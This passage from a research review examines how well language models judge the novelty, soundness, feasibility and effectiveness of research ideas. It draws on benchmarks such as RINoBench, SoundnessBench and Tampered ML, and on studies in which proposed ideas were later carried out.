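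The researchers then had the same two judges rate the questions' narrowness on a new scale of *source-boundedness*, from 0 for a question about a broader problem to 3 for one that directly studies or modifies the earlier paper's work. The authors' questions averaged 0.47 and GPT-5.5's averaged 1.17, even though the comparison used the least source-bound of GPT-5.5's five. In the 50 cases that the experts had seen, Gemini rated the authors' question less source-bound in 82% and DeepSeek did so in 90%.

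So the models could detect the narrowness, but they didn't lower a question's novelty score for it. This was partly the fault of the instructions, which defined novelty as going beyond the supplied papers and told the judges, when scoring a question alone, to ignore any other information about the field. A question could get full marks for addressing a gap if it took up a central weakness of one paper. The shogi question does well under these instructions, and none of the three scales covered whether a question's answer would interest anyone who wasn't already working on that paper's method.

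The experts' views on non-obviousness matched the models' views on source-boundedness about as often as expected by chance, though Sinhahajari and colleagues report strong agreement, in up to 76% of cases. Both models nearly always called the authors' question broader and Expert 1 usually preferred it, so they would match by chance in 66% to 71% of cases. They actually matched in 72% to 76%. Expert 2 matched the models in 46% to 50% of cases, slightly below chance. The generated questions are narrower as a group, but narrowness doesn't predict which of them an expert will reject.

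A second experiment also suggests that narrowness was only part of the problem. Under the original instructions, questions had to be specific and could not draw on themes from outside the supplied papers, which must have caused some of the narrowness. Without those instructions, the average source-boundedness of Gemini's best questions fell from 1.00 to 0.47, the same as for the authors' questions. Gemini, as judge, also gave its own questions lower ratings than before, down from 2.39 to 1.90 for originality and from 1.81 to 1.46 for non-obviousness. The experts still preferred the authors' questions in 62% and 56% of 50 new cases. The model judges still preferred the generated questions, but by less than before. Gemini chose them in 50% of cases and the authors' in 22%, while DeepSeek chose them in 40% and the authors' in 38%.

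### RINoBench: good reasons, inaccurate scores

RQ-Bench compares pairs of questions, whereas *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) tests whether models can rate a single idea correctly on a scale. Its benchmark, RINoBench, contains 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to the ICLR conference in 2022 and 2023, when reviewers still gave separate scores for novelty. Schopf and Färber kept papers whose reviewers roughly agreed and converted the scores to a scale from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel). A model then condensed each paper into a problem, an objective and an approach. The model being tested receives this summary with the titles and abstracts of about 25 related papers, and returns a score and an explanation.

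The models explained their judgments well but scored the ideas poorly. GPT-5's explanations covered 90% of the reviewers' points about what was already known and 86% of their points about what was new, and under 1% of its own points lacked support in the supplied texts. The main measure of the scores was macro-F1. For each of the five possible scores, it combines how often the judge is right when it gives that score with how many of the ideas that deserve the score receive it. It then averages the five results, and 100 is perfect. GPT-5 had the highest macro-F1 of the seven models, 17.2, but picking scores at random would get about 18.5. GPT-5's scores were off by 0.93 points on average, while giving every idea a 3 would be off by 0.86.

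Much of this is score compression. The judges mostly answered 3 or 4, and none correctly identified any idea that deserved a 1. Macro-F1 penalises this heavily because two of the five classes it averages are the rare extreme scores. It also gives no credit for ranking ideas correctly, so the scores could still contain information about novelty.

The models can explain an idea's novelty well and still score it badly because an explanation lists what is old and what is new, and the same list can support a 2 or a 4 depending on how much the new part matters. The models also wrote longer lists than the reviewers, which gave them more chances to match the reviewers' points. For every point about known work that the reviewers made, GPT-5 added about 1.2 others that the related papers supported.

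*Think-Probe-Respond* (Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, which did no better. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest macro-F1 of the six, at 17.1, and GPT-5.4 reached 15.1. The researchers suspected that the models' internal activity held more information about novelty than their scores showed, so they trained a simple classifier to predict the reviewers' score from that activity at the end of a model's reasoning. Across nine open models, the classifier reached macro-F1 values of 20.0 to 25.2, which are still low, and it used the extreme scores more often. Schopf and colleagues interpreted this as a mismatch between the models' internal assessments and their stated scores. But the classifier had learned how ICLR reviewers use the scale from 1,104 scored examples, which may account for some of the gain.

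Reviewers' novelty scores are a doubtful standard. Liu and Zhai found that, among the papers from the same two conferences with the highest and lowest novelty scores, 93.5% were either high in technical novelty and accepted or low and rejected. Scores from RAG-Novelty, an automatic scorer that uses retrieved literature, correlated at 0.69 with the reviewers' technical novelty scores. The correlation was still 0.68 when the researchers swapped in the material retrieved for a random other paper, and it disappeared among accepted papers. RAG-Novelty's scores apparently reflected general quality, as inferred from the title and abstract. A judge that assessed only novelty could therefore do badly against such labels, even though one that didn't assess novelty at all could do well.

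### A stricter question helps some judges

The evidence is more favourable when the judge only has to separate clear extremes. For *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) collected top-rated ICLR 2026 papers whose reviewers had praised their originality, and bottom-rated ones whose reviewers had disputed it. They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 generate ideas from a bare request, all of which they counted as not novel. As a check, a computer science professor compared 30 generated ideas with ideas from the top-rated papers, without knowing which were generated. The professor preferred the human idea every time, including in the 25 pairs that the strongest model judge had got wrong.

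The standard instructions were to act as a senior reviewer and not to credit trivial innovation. With them, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a macro-F1 of 80.5 on the human papers and 88.9 when generated ideas replaced the weak papers. This test has two categories instead of five, so the figures aren't comparable with those from RINoBench. The top and bottom papers also differed in overall rating, so general quality may have helped the model tell them apart. Still, Opus 4.6 did not treat every fluent generated idea as new.

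Other judges did worse, and small changes in prompt wording had large and inconsistent effects. On the set with generated ideas, removing the warning about trivial innovation raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 69.1 to 81.8 but lowered Claude Opus 4.5's from 78.4 to 70.3, so a laboratory that finds a good prompt for one model has to test it again when it changes models. In pairwise comparisons, telling a judge that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not could change its verdict on more than half of the pairs. Sternlicht and colleagues point out that when a judge gives opposite verdicts on the same pair, at least one must be wrong, whatever the true label is.

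### What a literature search adds

A judge without a search tool will miss papers published after its training and may miss obscure earlier ones. Shahid, Radensky and colleagues (2025), in *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas*, describe a system that searches the literature before judging. It collects candidate papers by keyword and by matching passages, then keeps the 100 whose embeddings are most similar to the idea's. A model ranks these by how well they match the idea's purpose, mechanism, evaluation and field of application, and the judge compares the idea with the top ten.

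The choice of those ten papers greatly affected the results. The full system correctly rejected 89.7% of 58 ideas that were not novel, compared with 13.8% when the re-ranker considered only general relevance and 5.2% with keyword search alone. The general re-ranker's ten papers included about eight of the full system's ten, so the verdict may often depend on one or two papers. But this test contained no novel ideas, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored 100%. The judge was right 81% of the time on the main test set of 32 ideas, which supplied 13 of those 58 and also contained novel ideas. Shahid and colleagues also note that the same annotators labelled the test ideas and the examples in the judge's instructions, which may have given their system an advantage.

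A judge may not use the papers it is given. When Liu and Zhai put an exact copy of a paper into the pool, RAG-Novelty lowered the paper's score in only 28% of cases. The system presented in *OpenNovelty* (2026), which compares a paper's contributions with retrieved work and cites its evidence, did far better in Liu and Zhai's tests. It identified every exact copy, at least 96% of paraphrases and 76% to 78% of the cases with scattered claims, and it raised no false alarms on 99 unaltered papers. Sternlicht and colleagues saw smaller benefits from giving their judges five related abstracts. GPT-5.4's score on the human papers rose from 66.6 to 72.6, while Opus 4.6's hardly changed.

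All these systems depend on the search finding the right paper, and that is hard to verify. *OpenNovelty* acknowledges that no reference set yet exists for measuring whether its search finds the right papers, and proposes to build one from papers that reviewers cite against claims of novelty. *NoveltyScope* notes that a verdict holds only for the collection searched. Finding no close match is weak evidence of novelty if the closest match is in another field's journals or uses different terms.

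Even after a perfect search, a judge would still have to decide how much a difference matters. The definition Shahid and colleagues gave their annotators counts an idea as novel if it differs from every retrieved paper in its purpose, mechanism or evaluation, combines these in a new way, or applies them in a new field. GPT-5.5's shogi question would probably be novel by that definition if no one has studied AlphaZero under the entering-king rule.

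## Soundness: whether a model can reject a flawed plan before it is run

Real research plans can have the same fault as the painkiller study with no comparison group. One example is the plan for FreeLM, a small language model from an ICLR submission. Its developers hypothesised that a small model can handle a wide range of tasks without separate training for each if it is trained on many tasks in one common format. This was plausible, since similar training had already helped other models with unfamiliar tasks. They planned to test this by comparing FreeLM on seven standard language tasks with other models, including GPT-3, which is more than 500 times as large. But FreeLM's training material included examples from those tasks or very similar ones, so it could outperform the other models even if training on one task did nothing for any other. A loss to GPT-3 would not count against the hypothesis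 either, because GPT-3's size could explain it.

The flaw is visible in the plan, because the developers remove two of the seven tasks from the training material in a later experiment. One way to find such flaws is to ask which result would count against the hypothesis. *What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) requires every proposal in its benchmark to state in advance which observation would prove it wrong.

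### 1,099 plans without their results

FreeLM's plan is in SoundnessBench, which Ho and colleagues built from 35,209 ICLR submissions from 2022 to 2026. Reviewers had given each paper a separate soundness score of up to 4. Ho and colleagues kept papers whose reviewers were fairly confident and roughly agreed. They labelled a paper sound if its average score was at least 3 and unsound if it was at most 2, and dropped the rest. Gemini 2.5 Pro then extracted the original plan from each remaining paper, staying close to the paper's wording but leaving out the results, and other models checked the extracted claims against the paper. The final set has 641 sound plans and 458 unsound ones.

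Twelve models read each hypothesis with its planned experiments, wrote a justification and rated the plan's rigour as high or low. With the standard prompt, they approved 91.8% of the sound plans on average, but also 74.0% of the unsound ones. Ho and colleagues then told the models to answer "low" unless the plan was clearly rigorous. With this stricter prompt, the models approved only 19.9% of the unsound plans, but they also approved only 36.2% of the sound ones.

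| Model | Unsound plans approved, standard prompt | Sound plans approved, standard prompt | Unsound plans approved, strict prompt | Sound plans approved, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 74.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.8% | 94.8% | 5.6% | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.8% | 97.2% | 27.8% | 66.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.0% | 96.1% | 10.9% | 35.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.5% | 98.9% | 12.9% | 25.0% |
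| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.0% | 99.4% | 60.7% | 76.1% |
| Mean of all 12 | 74.0% | 91.8% | 19.9% | 36.2% |

As with novelty, a prompt that helps one model can make another's judgments useless. GPT-5.4 made the fewest false approvals with the standard prompt, but it rejected all 1,099 plans with the strict one. Claude Opus 4.6 responded more usefully to the strict prompt and still approved two thirds of the sound plans.

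Most of the extra rejections under the strict prompt look like mistakes, though some would be correct if the models had found faults that the conference reviewers missed. Ho and colleagues checked for this by looking at the sound plans whose papers the conference had chosen for talks or spotlights. The models rejected 61.3% of these, close to the 63.8% they rejected among all sound plans.

The wording of the standard prompt probably contributed to the false approvals. It defined "high" as a strong scientific contribution with a clear and meaningful hypothesis as well as rigorous experiments, so a judge could let an attractive hypothesis make up for a weak design. The prompt also offered no middle option. GPT-5.4 listed several doubts about FreeLM, then wrote that, with only two choices, the plan was closer to high than to low. The 74.0% figure is therefore specific to these models and this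 prompt.

### What an approval is worth

The value of an approval also depends on what share of the ideas are sound. Suppose a system produces 1,000 ideas and 200 of them are sound. A judge with the average approval rates under the standard prompt approves 0.918 × 200 = 184 sound ideas and 0.740 × 800 = 592 unsound ones. Only 24% of the approved ideas are sound, compared with 20% before any judging.

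| Judge | Sound ideas approved | Unsound ideas approved | Sound share of approved ideas | Projects run per sound idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | 200 | 800 | 20% | 5.0 |
| Average model, standard prompt | 184 | 592 | 24% | 4.2 |
| Average model, strict prompt | 72 | 159 | 31% | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.4, standard prompt | 149 | 283 | 35% | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict prompt | 133 | 222 | 37% | 2.7 |

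The strict prompt raises the share of kept ideas that are sound to 31%, but it discards 64% of the sound ideas. Choosing a better model helps more than making an average one stricter, since GPT-5.4 with the standard prompt gives a higher share and keeps twice as many sound ideas.

A rejection is also more likely to be correct with the standard prompt than with the strict one. With the standard prompt, the average model rejects 224 of the 1,000 ideas, and 93% of those are unsound. With the strict prompt, it rejects 768, of which 83% are unsound, hardly more than the 80% among all 1,000 ideas. A laboratory could therefore sensibly use the standard prompt to discard the worst plans, as long as it did not assume the remaining plans were sound. Results in practice would probably be worse, because SoundnessBench leaves out the middling plans that are hardest to classify.

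### Reviewers who had seen the results

The most serious objection to SoundnessBench is that its labels come from conference reviewers who read whole papers, while the models saw only plans. A reviewer may have given a low soundness score because of weak results or careless analysis, which no judge could have known from the plan. Some faults appear only when someone runs the study, which may be one reason ratings of ideas can fall after execution.

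Ho and colleagues answered this by asking 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the plans from the hypothesis and experiments alone, with one researcher per plan. The average false approval rate on these plans was 65.3% by the conference reviewers' labels and 64.8% by the researchers' labels.

The published percentages also imply how often the two groups of people disagreed:

| | Experts called it sound | Experts called it unsound |
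|---|---|---|
| Conference reviewers rated it sound | 69 | 50 |
| Conference reviewers rated it unsound | 17 | 191 |

The experts approved only 17 of the 208 plans that reviewers had rated unsound, which suggests that the results did not lead reviewers to condemn many good plans. The experts disagreed with reviewers much more often in the other direction, rejecting 50 plans from papers that reviewers had found sound. So the objection explains few of the false approvals. It applies more to the count of wrongly rejected plans, because some of these also looked unsound to experts with the same information. Even by the experts' labels, though, models given the strict prompt approved only 32.5% of the sound plans.

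The same counts allow a rough comparison between models and people. By the conference reviewers' labels, the experts approved 58% of the sound plans and 8% of the unsound ones. GPT-5.4, with the standard prompt, approved about as many sound plans (56%) but more than three times as many unsound ones (27%). Ho and colleagues caution that their annotations don't establish how well people can do, and with only one judgment per plan, there is no way to measure how much experts differ. Still, the plans evidently contained enough information for a person to reject most of the unsound ones.

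### Memory, model size, literature and length

ICLR papers and reviews are public, so a model may have read them during training. Ho and colleagues repeated the test on 2026 submissions, using only models whose training ended before those papers appeared. The false approval rate was 77.5%, slightly higher than the 73.9% on the full set. Masking method names changed the rates by about one percentage point. Neither result suggests that the models were recognising papers.

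Larger models were not reliably stricter. In the Qwen3.5 family, the false approval rate was 69.0% for the model with 2 billion parameters, 80.8% for the one with 35 billion, and 73.4% for the largest, with 122 billion. Training models to be agreeable assistants, a suspected cause of excessive approval, made almost no difference to the 35-billion model, whose rate was 81.0% before that training and 80.8% after. Both comparisons cover only one family, and GPT-5.4's much lower rate shows that some difference between models matters a great deal.

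A literature search did not help much either. ScholarEval, a system that looks up earlier work on each proposed method, scores the method's soundness from 0 to 10. With a pass mark of 5 or 6, it approved all 350 plans for which it could score every method. With a pass mark of 8, it approved 73.3% of the sound plans and 66.0% of the unsound ones. That is more balanced than the standard prompt, which approved nearly everything in this group, but ScholarEval still approved unsound plans almost as often as sound ones. Earlier papers can show that a method has worked before, but that does not establish whether the new experiment isolates the method's effect.

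The test of surface features is less reassuring than Ho and colleagues suggest. They classified plans by length alone, with a cut-off midway between the average lengths of sound and unsound plans. This rule approved 63.3% of the sound plans and 41.5% of the unsound ones. In the example with 200 sound ideas out of 1,000, 28% of its approvals would be sound, compared with 24% for the average model, although using the labels to set the cut-off gave it some advantage. Ho and colleagues argue that such features can't explain the models' errors, since the rule rejects too many sound plans and the models approve too many unsound ones. But a judge that relied on length with a more lenient cut-off would also approve too many unsound plans. False approvals were common whether reviewers had rated a paper's presentation low (71.4%) or high (76.7%), though rewriting the same text in different styles would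 be a better test of whether style matters.

At least one model's approvals depended on the method. Ho and colleagues took 100 sound plans and replaced the datasets and measures with ones from another field, as if a speech recognition study measured success on photographs. GPT-5.4 approved 77% of the original plans and 1% of the altered ones. So GPT-5.4 can detect an absurd mismatch, and its remaining false approvals come from subtler faults.

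### Newer models and small planted flaws

The models in SoundnessBench are no longer the strongest. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, on flaws much smaller than swapped datasets. The researchers reconstructed experiment plans from papers that leading machine-learning conferences had selected for talks or spotlights. A model then edited each plan to add one methodological flaw, typically changing about 2% of the text. The most common flaw, in 20.5% of the pairs of original and edited plans, was a confounded comparison, where something else changes along with the factor under study. Other edits gave one method an unfair advantage or let test data leak into training.

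This design avoids the dispute over reviewers' labels. The edited plan only has to be worse than the original in the one respect that changed, so the original doesn't have to be perfect and its results don't matter.

The judge saw both versions and had to pick the sounder one, once in each order. Opus 5 chose the original both times in 77.9% of the 1,858 pairs, compared with 25% for random guessing. Fable 5 declined to answer 7.8% of the pairs and chose the original both times in 79.6% of the rest. Claude Opus 4.6, which was also in SoundnessBench, scored 43%. The newer models are clearly better. The pairs were also harder than usual, because the researchers had removed those that several models solved easily.

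Some of the remaining errors may come from the benchmark. People with graduate training in machine learning checked 210 pairs, and Ebadian and colleagues estimate from this that 86% of all the pairs contain a real and consequential flaw. A perfect judge that guessed at random on the other 14% would score 93%, so Opus 5, at 77.9%, is about 15 points below the ceiling rather than 22.

The checkers found the task hard too. Before they learned which version had the flaw, they preferred the original in only 59% of pairs. After the researchers revealed the flaw, the checkers accepted it as real and serious in 63% of the cases where they had chosen the flawed version. These figures aren't a fair measure of human skill, since the sample favoured pairs that models had failed and the first choice was mainly a warm-up, but they suggest that people also overlook flaws that seem obvious once pointed out.

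A laboratory rarely has a sound version of a plan to compare with a flawed one. Ebadian and colleagues therefore had the models score plans one at a time, from 0 to 100, using 1,000 of the pairs. Opus 5 again did best, but it gave the original the higher score in only 68.8% of pairs, counting ties as half, where guessing would give 50%. Every model did 4 to 19 percentage points worse than when it compared the two plans directly. In the kind of screening that SoundnessBench simulates, even Opus 5 would often rate a flawed plan at least as highly as the sound plan it came from.

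A model that can find flaws may still judge whole proposals poorly. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher preferred. It used 92 pairs where the researcher was confident and saw a large difference in quality. Fable 5 was right 60% of the time, and no other model was clearly better than chance. *TASTE* estimates that other experts would be right 77% of the time. The preferences also reflected importance, novelty and practicality, and the sample was small, so the result is weak evidence about soundness alone. Models erred partly because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although their instructions warned against this.

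### Noticing a fault and approving anyway

In many false approvals, the model correctly describes the flaw. Another plan in SoundnessBench is for a speech-processing system that trains on both sound and video but runs on only one of them. Its hypothesis is partly that the system will use less computation, but none of the listed metrics measures computation. GPT-5.4 called this omission important but still approved the plan. Claude Opus 4.6 also approved it, suggesting that the plan might cover computation implicitly.

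Models reviewing finished work also raise concerns that their scores don't reflect. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (2026) describes articles that human experts scored low but models did not. In several cases the models also mentioned weak methods, but in a more positive tone. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) found that model reviewers often raised concerns about a paper's integrity but still scored it high enough for acceptance.

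Rejecting every plan in which the model finds an important fault, whatever its verdict, would mean rejecting some sound plans. GPT-5.4 found a "significant concern" in a plan that reviewers had rated sound, for protecting private data while adjusting a language model's behaviour. It was right to approve the plan anyway, because the missing details did not undermine the design. If a model lists faults in almost every plan, the list alone can't separate good plans from bad ones, so the judge has to decide which faults would make the result worthless.

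Ebadian and colleagues found direct evidence that models fail at this step. They examined 8,781 cases in which a model picked the original plan when the two were shown in one order and the flawed version when the order was reversed. In 85.5% of these cases, the model's reasoning for the correct choice had identified exactly the planted flaw. In one pair, the flawed plan left certain failures out of the calculation of a win rate. A model called this a red flag when it read the original first and an ideal solution when it read the original second. Models also defended flawed designs because the designs followed common practice or described their procedure in more detail. In one case, a model preferred a plan that disclosed a leak of information to one that left the procedure unspecified.

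More specific instructions can correct some of these errors. Ebadian and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on 896 difficult pairs when told that one design contained a flaw, and better still when also told the type of flaw. Even a general instruction can improve detection in finished papers. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two older models found few of 145 planted errors under an ordinary prompt, but roughly twice as many when one sentence instructed them to verify the content.

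Telling a judge that a flaw exists works well when one of two plans is certain to have one. In ordinary screening, where a plan may have no flaw, the same hint could produce false rejections, as the strict prompt did in SoundnessBench. A safer approach is to give the judge separate reviews of both plans that grade each fault as critical, notable or minor. This improved accuracy, especially for Opus 4.7, without any hint that one plan contained a planted flaw. However, it still required two versions to compare. When Ebadian and colleagues tried to improve single-plan scoring, even rubrics written for each item did not close the gap with paired comparison.

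## Feasibility and effectiveness: ratings before and after the work is done

A plan without design flaws can still fail because the team can't carry it out or because the method doesn't work. A feasibility rating is a guess about the first risk, and a rating of expected effectiveness is a guess about the second.

Feasibility depends on who carries out an idea as well as on the idea itself. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Claude 4.5 Sonnet proposed ways to improve the training of a small mathematics model. When Claude also wrote the code, 84% of its ideas ran to a valid result, compared with only 42% when GPT-5 wrote the code for the same ideas. No single feasibility score could have been accurate for both models. An idea that runs successfully may also fail to improve the mathematics model.

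### Expert guesses before anyone had tried

Si and colleagues collected a large set of such guesses in 2024. They paid 49 language-processing researchers to each write one idea for a new prompting method, a way of wording requests so that a model answers better. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics. Its ranker chose 49 from thousands of candidates, and the first author separately chose 49 by hand, some of them the same. Then 79 experts wrote 298 reviews without knowing where any idea came from.

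The experts gave the human ideas an average of 4.84 out of 10 for novelty, the ranker's choices 5.64 and the hand-picked model ideas 5.81. The model ideas' lead in novelty was statistically significant whether the researchers analyzed the scores by review, by idea or by reviewer. Scores for feasibility (6.61 for human ideas and 6.34 for the ranker's choices) and expected effectiveness (5.13 and 5.47) did not differ significantly. The human ideas were probably not the writers' best, since 37 of the 49 writers thought up their idea for the study. On average, they ranked it in about the top 43% of their own past ideas.

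Model judges could not reproduce the experts' verdicts. Of the five judges tested on the highest- and lowest-rated ideas, the ranker did best, with 53.3% correct, and the other four scored between 43.3% and 51.7%. That is 26 to 32 correct answers out of 60, so none of the judges did clearly better or worse than guessing. The ranker also seems to have passed over good candidates, because the ideas it chose averaged 4.85 overall, while the hand-picked ones averaged 5.34.

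### Forty-three projects

The same three researchers then had some of the ideas carried out, and reported the results in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*. They recruited 43 experienced researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea from their preferred topics. Nineteen received an idea written by a person and 24 received one written by a language model. The participants could change details of the experiments but not the core method. They spent an average of about 103 hours each and delivered the code and a four-page paper. Then 58 experts wrote 181 blind reviews, four or five per project.

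| Score out of 10 | Human ideas, before and after | Change | Model ideas, before and after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91, 4.90 | −0.010 | 5.78, 4.73 | −1.049 |
| Excitement | 4.40, 4.48 | +0.078 | 5.65, 3.90 | −1.760 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83, 4.78 | −0.052 | 6.00, 4.13 | −1.879 |
| Overall | 4.60, 3.97 | −0.628 | 5.38, 3.41 | −1.976 |

Model ideas scored significantly higher than human ideas on all four measures before the work was done, and lower on all four afterward. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on every measure.

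It is safe to conclude that the model ideas lost their lead, but the evidence that they ended up worse than the human ideas is weaker. When each of the 181 reviews is counted as a separate data point, the human ideas score significantly higher on excitement, effectiveness, soundness and the overall score. But several reviews of one project are not independent evidence about model ideas in general. When the researchers averaged the reviews for each project, none of the final differences was significant.

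Feasibility held up much better than effectiveness. Researchers could do nearly everything the model had proposed. Of the 66 people who began a project, 23 did not finish, but only one stopped because the idea was too vague to carry out. However, much of what the model proposed did not help. The finished projects based on the model's ideas averaged 4.13 for measured effectiveness, on a scale where 3 means mostly level with existing methods and 5 means mixed results.

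### What reviewers noticed only afterwards

Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the method would work and asked how exciting that would be. One wrote of a model-generated idea for reducing social bias, "This is pretty hard to predict", and added that success would make it a solid paper. Reviewers of the finished projects could see the results, and they criticised another model-generated idea, a chain of prompts meant to produce empathetic answers, because it hardly improved on simply asking for empathy.

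After seeing the results, reviewers also complained much more often than at the proposal stage about missing comparisons with stronger methods, unusual metrics, heavy computing requirements and findings that might not carry over to other tasks. A reader could have found many of these faults in the proposals.

Some of the original appeal came from work that would have taken too much time and money to do. One model idea proposed having native speakers of several languages rate a model's answers, and a reviewer called this a possible major contribution. The researcher who ran the project replaced the native speakers with a model judge to save time and money, and a later reviewer listed the lack of human evaluation as a weakness. Six of the 24 model ideas lost a human evaluation in this way, and none of the human ideas did. This explains little of the overall result, since the overall score fell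 by an average of 2.009 without those six ideas and 1.976 with them.

The judges in both rounds were people, so language models are not alone in overrating attractive proposals. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, report a related problem with judging from the text alone. In ten of 26 pairs, a judge rated an untested rewrite of an idea above the version its authors had carried out, and access to a literature search did not prevent this. Some of the rewrites may have been better.

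First-round scores were also poor predictors of which individual projects would score well in the second round. For model ideas, the correlation between the two rounds was −0.019 for novelty, −0.321 for excitement, 0.172 for effectiveness and −0.092 overall. For human ideas, the four correlations ranged from −0.084 to 0.205. With 24 projects, a correlation must exceed about 0.40 in either direction to be significant, so even the −0.321 may be due to chance.

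Noise in the ratings would weaken these correlations even if the first reviewers had some skill. Suppose real quality accounted for 30% of the variance in the first scores and 50% in the second. Even if quality stayed the same, the two sets of scores would correlate at only √(0.3 × 0.5) = 0.39. The study therefore cannot show whether the first reviewers had a little foresight or none.

### Other explanations for the fall

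One alternative explanation is regression to the mean, if the executed model ideas had received unusually generous first reviews. This can be checked against the first study's average scores for all 49 human ideas and both sets of 49 model ideas. The executed model ideas had started above average, scoring 6.00 for expected effectiveness, compared with 5.48 for the ranker's choices and 5.57 for the hand-picked ones. The executed human ideas had started below average, at 4.83 compared with 5.10.

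If all of that was luck, it would account for a difference of 0.70 to 0.79 between the two changes in effectiveness, depending on which of the two sets of model ideas is the comparison.

| Score | Most that regression to the mean would explain | Actual difference between the two changes |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 0.11 | 1.04 |
| Excitement | 0.63 | 1.84 |
| Effectiveness | 0.79 | 1.83 |
| Overall | 0.65 | 1.35 |

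So regression to the mean could have produced up to 48% of the difference in the overall score, but it explains almost none of the difference in novelty.

The change of reviewers is less of a problem. The second panel read papers instead of proposals and may have applied a stricter standard, which could explain why even the human ideas' overall score fell by 0.628. But a uniformly stricter panel would have marked both groups down equally, and the human ideas kept their scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness. The effectiveness score did change meaning, from a forecast in the first round to a description of actual results in the second. This makes its fall more informative, because it measures the error in the forecast.

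Uneven effort is harder to rule out, because researchers spent an average of 112.6 hours on each human idea and 93.7 on each model idea. However, the reviewers rated the code equally good in both groups and found the projects almost equally faithful to the original ideas.

### Ideas from newer models

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now several generations old, and newer models can produce ideas that work. In the automated experiments, by some of the same researchers, the best of 50 ideas from Claude 4.5 Sonnet raised the mathematics model's accuracy from 48.0% to 60.4%. When Claude could see earlier results and try again, accuracy reached 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% achieved by the best student in a Stanford course that had set the same task. On a second task, training a small language model as quickly as possible, AI-generated ideas cut the time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, but the best human solution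 took 2.1 minutes.

These results don't show whether the gap between ratings and outcomes has closed. Nobody rated the ideas before the program ran them, and the figures are for the best idea out of many. A generator's best idea can be excellent even when most of its ideas fail, and that is when a good judge would be most useful.

Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, studied newer generators, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but did not carry out any of the models' ideas. They gave each model the earlier work behind 11,683 published papers and asked for a new idea. Between 47.1% and 64.2% of the models' ideas rested on a need to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12.1% of the ideas in the papers. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas scored about as well as the human ones for naming a precise obstacle. A reviewer could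 not tell from one such proposal that the model uses the same approach about half the time.

In economics, *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) compares AI-generated research with human research and finds a larger gap in the quality of the ideas (2.23 standard deviations) than in their execution (0.90). This is further evidence that poor execution alone does not explain why model ideas disappoint, though the study covers a different field and does not follow the same ideas from proposal to result.

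### Picking the better idea in advance

A judge can also predict the outcome of an experiment instead of scoring an idea's qualities. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing methods from conference papers, removed the results, and asked which method had won on most of the paper's benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs, gave it a literature search, and tested it on 1,585 pairs in which at least one idea was newer than the model's training data. It got 77% right. Without the extra training it got about 52%, and other models of the time scored about the same.

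Wen and colleagues are too harsh on the untrained models when they call 52% no better than guessing. As in the tests with planted flaws, an answer counted only if the model chose the better idea in both orders, so flipping a coin for each order would score 25%. A score near 50% could come from a model that guessed but always picked the same idea in both orders, or from one that had some ability to identify the better idea but whose choice often changed with the order.

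The human comparison used 45 pairs and 25 experts, five for each topic. The experts' majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the trained system was right on 29 (64.4%). The best expert on each topic, picked after the answers were known, reached 60.0%. The sample is small, but the results provide no evidence that experts can judge these pairs well from a description.

The system also predicted results for 33 comparisons from the execution project, each between a new idea and an existing method, and got 21 right (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. The ideas had never appeared online, so the answers could not have been in the model's training data. The result is still only mildly encouraging, because always picking the existing method might also do well on this set if most of the new ideas failed.

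The training did not remove the influence of surface features. Wen and colleagues used a model to propose 289 features that the system might favour, such as greater complexity or a more specialised method. On average, the system was right 81.3% of the time when the better idea had the feature and 68.5% when the worse one did. The system evidently used more than these features, although they may have helped it.

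A much smaller model can learn the same task. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, built 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards and trained a model with 8 billion parameters. It reached 77.1% under the same strict rule, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without special training. The trained model did better when the real difference between the ideas was large (84.6%) than when it was small (70.9%), as one would expect if its judgments tracked real merit. GPT-5 did worse on the large differences (56.0%) than on the small ones (61.9%), though only 91 pairs had large differences.

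The trained model's advantage did not carry over to fields outside language processing, where it scored 45.7% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. Other versions learned to explain their choices, but the explanations were not always a reliable guide to how they chose. Mule and colleagues found that one version often justified its choice by calling an idea more recent, even when the descriptions contained no dates.

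Judges do no better when they can read complete programs. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could pick the better of two finished machine-learning programs, using 18,438 pairs. DeepSeek-V3.2 was right 61.5% of the time and GPT-5.1 58.8%. Guessing gives 50%, and always choosing the more complex program gives 50.8%. When DeepSeek ranked longer lists, the rank correlation with the true order was only about 0.23. Even so, an agent that used these predictions to decide what to run reached good solutions six times faster.

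### Predicting how large the gain will be

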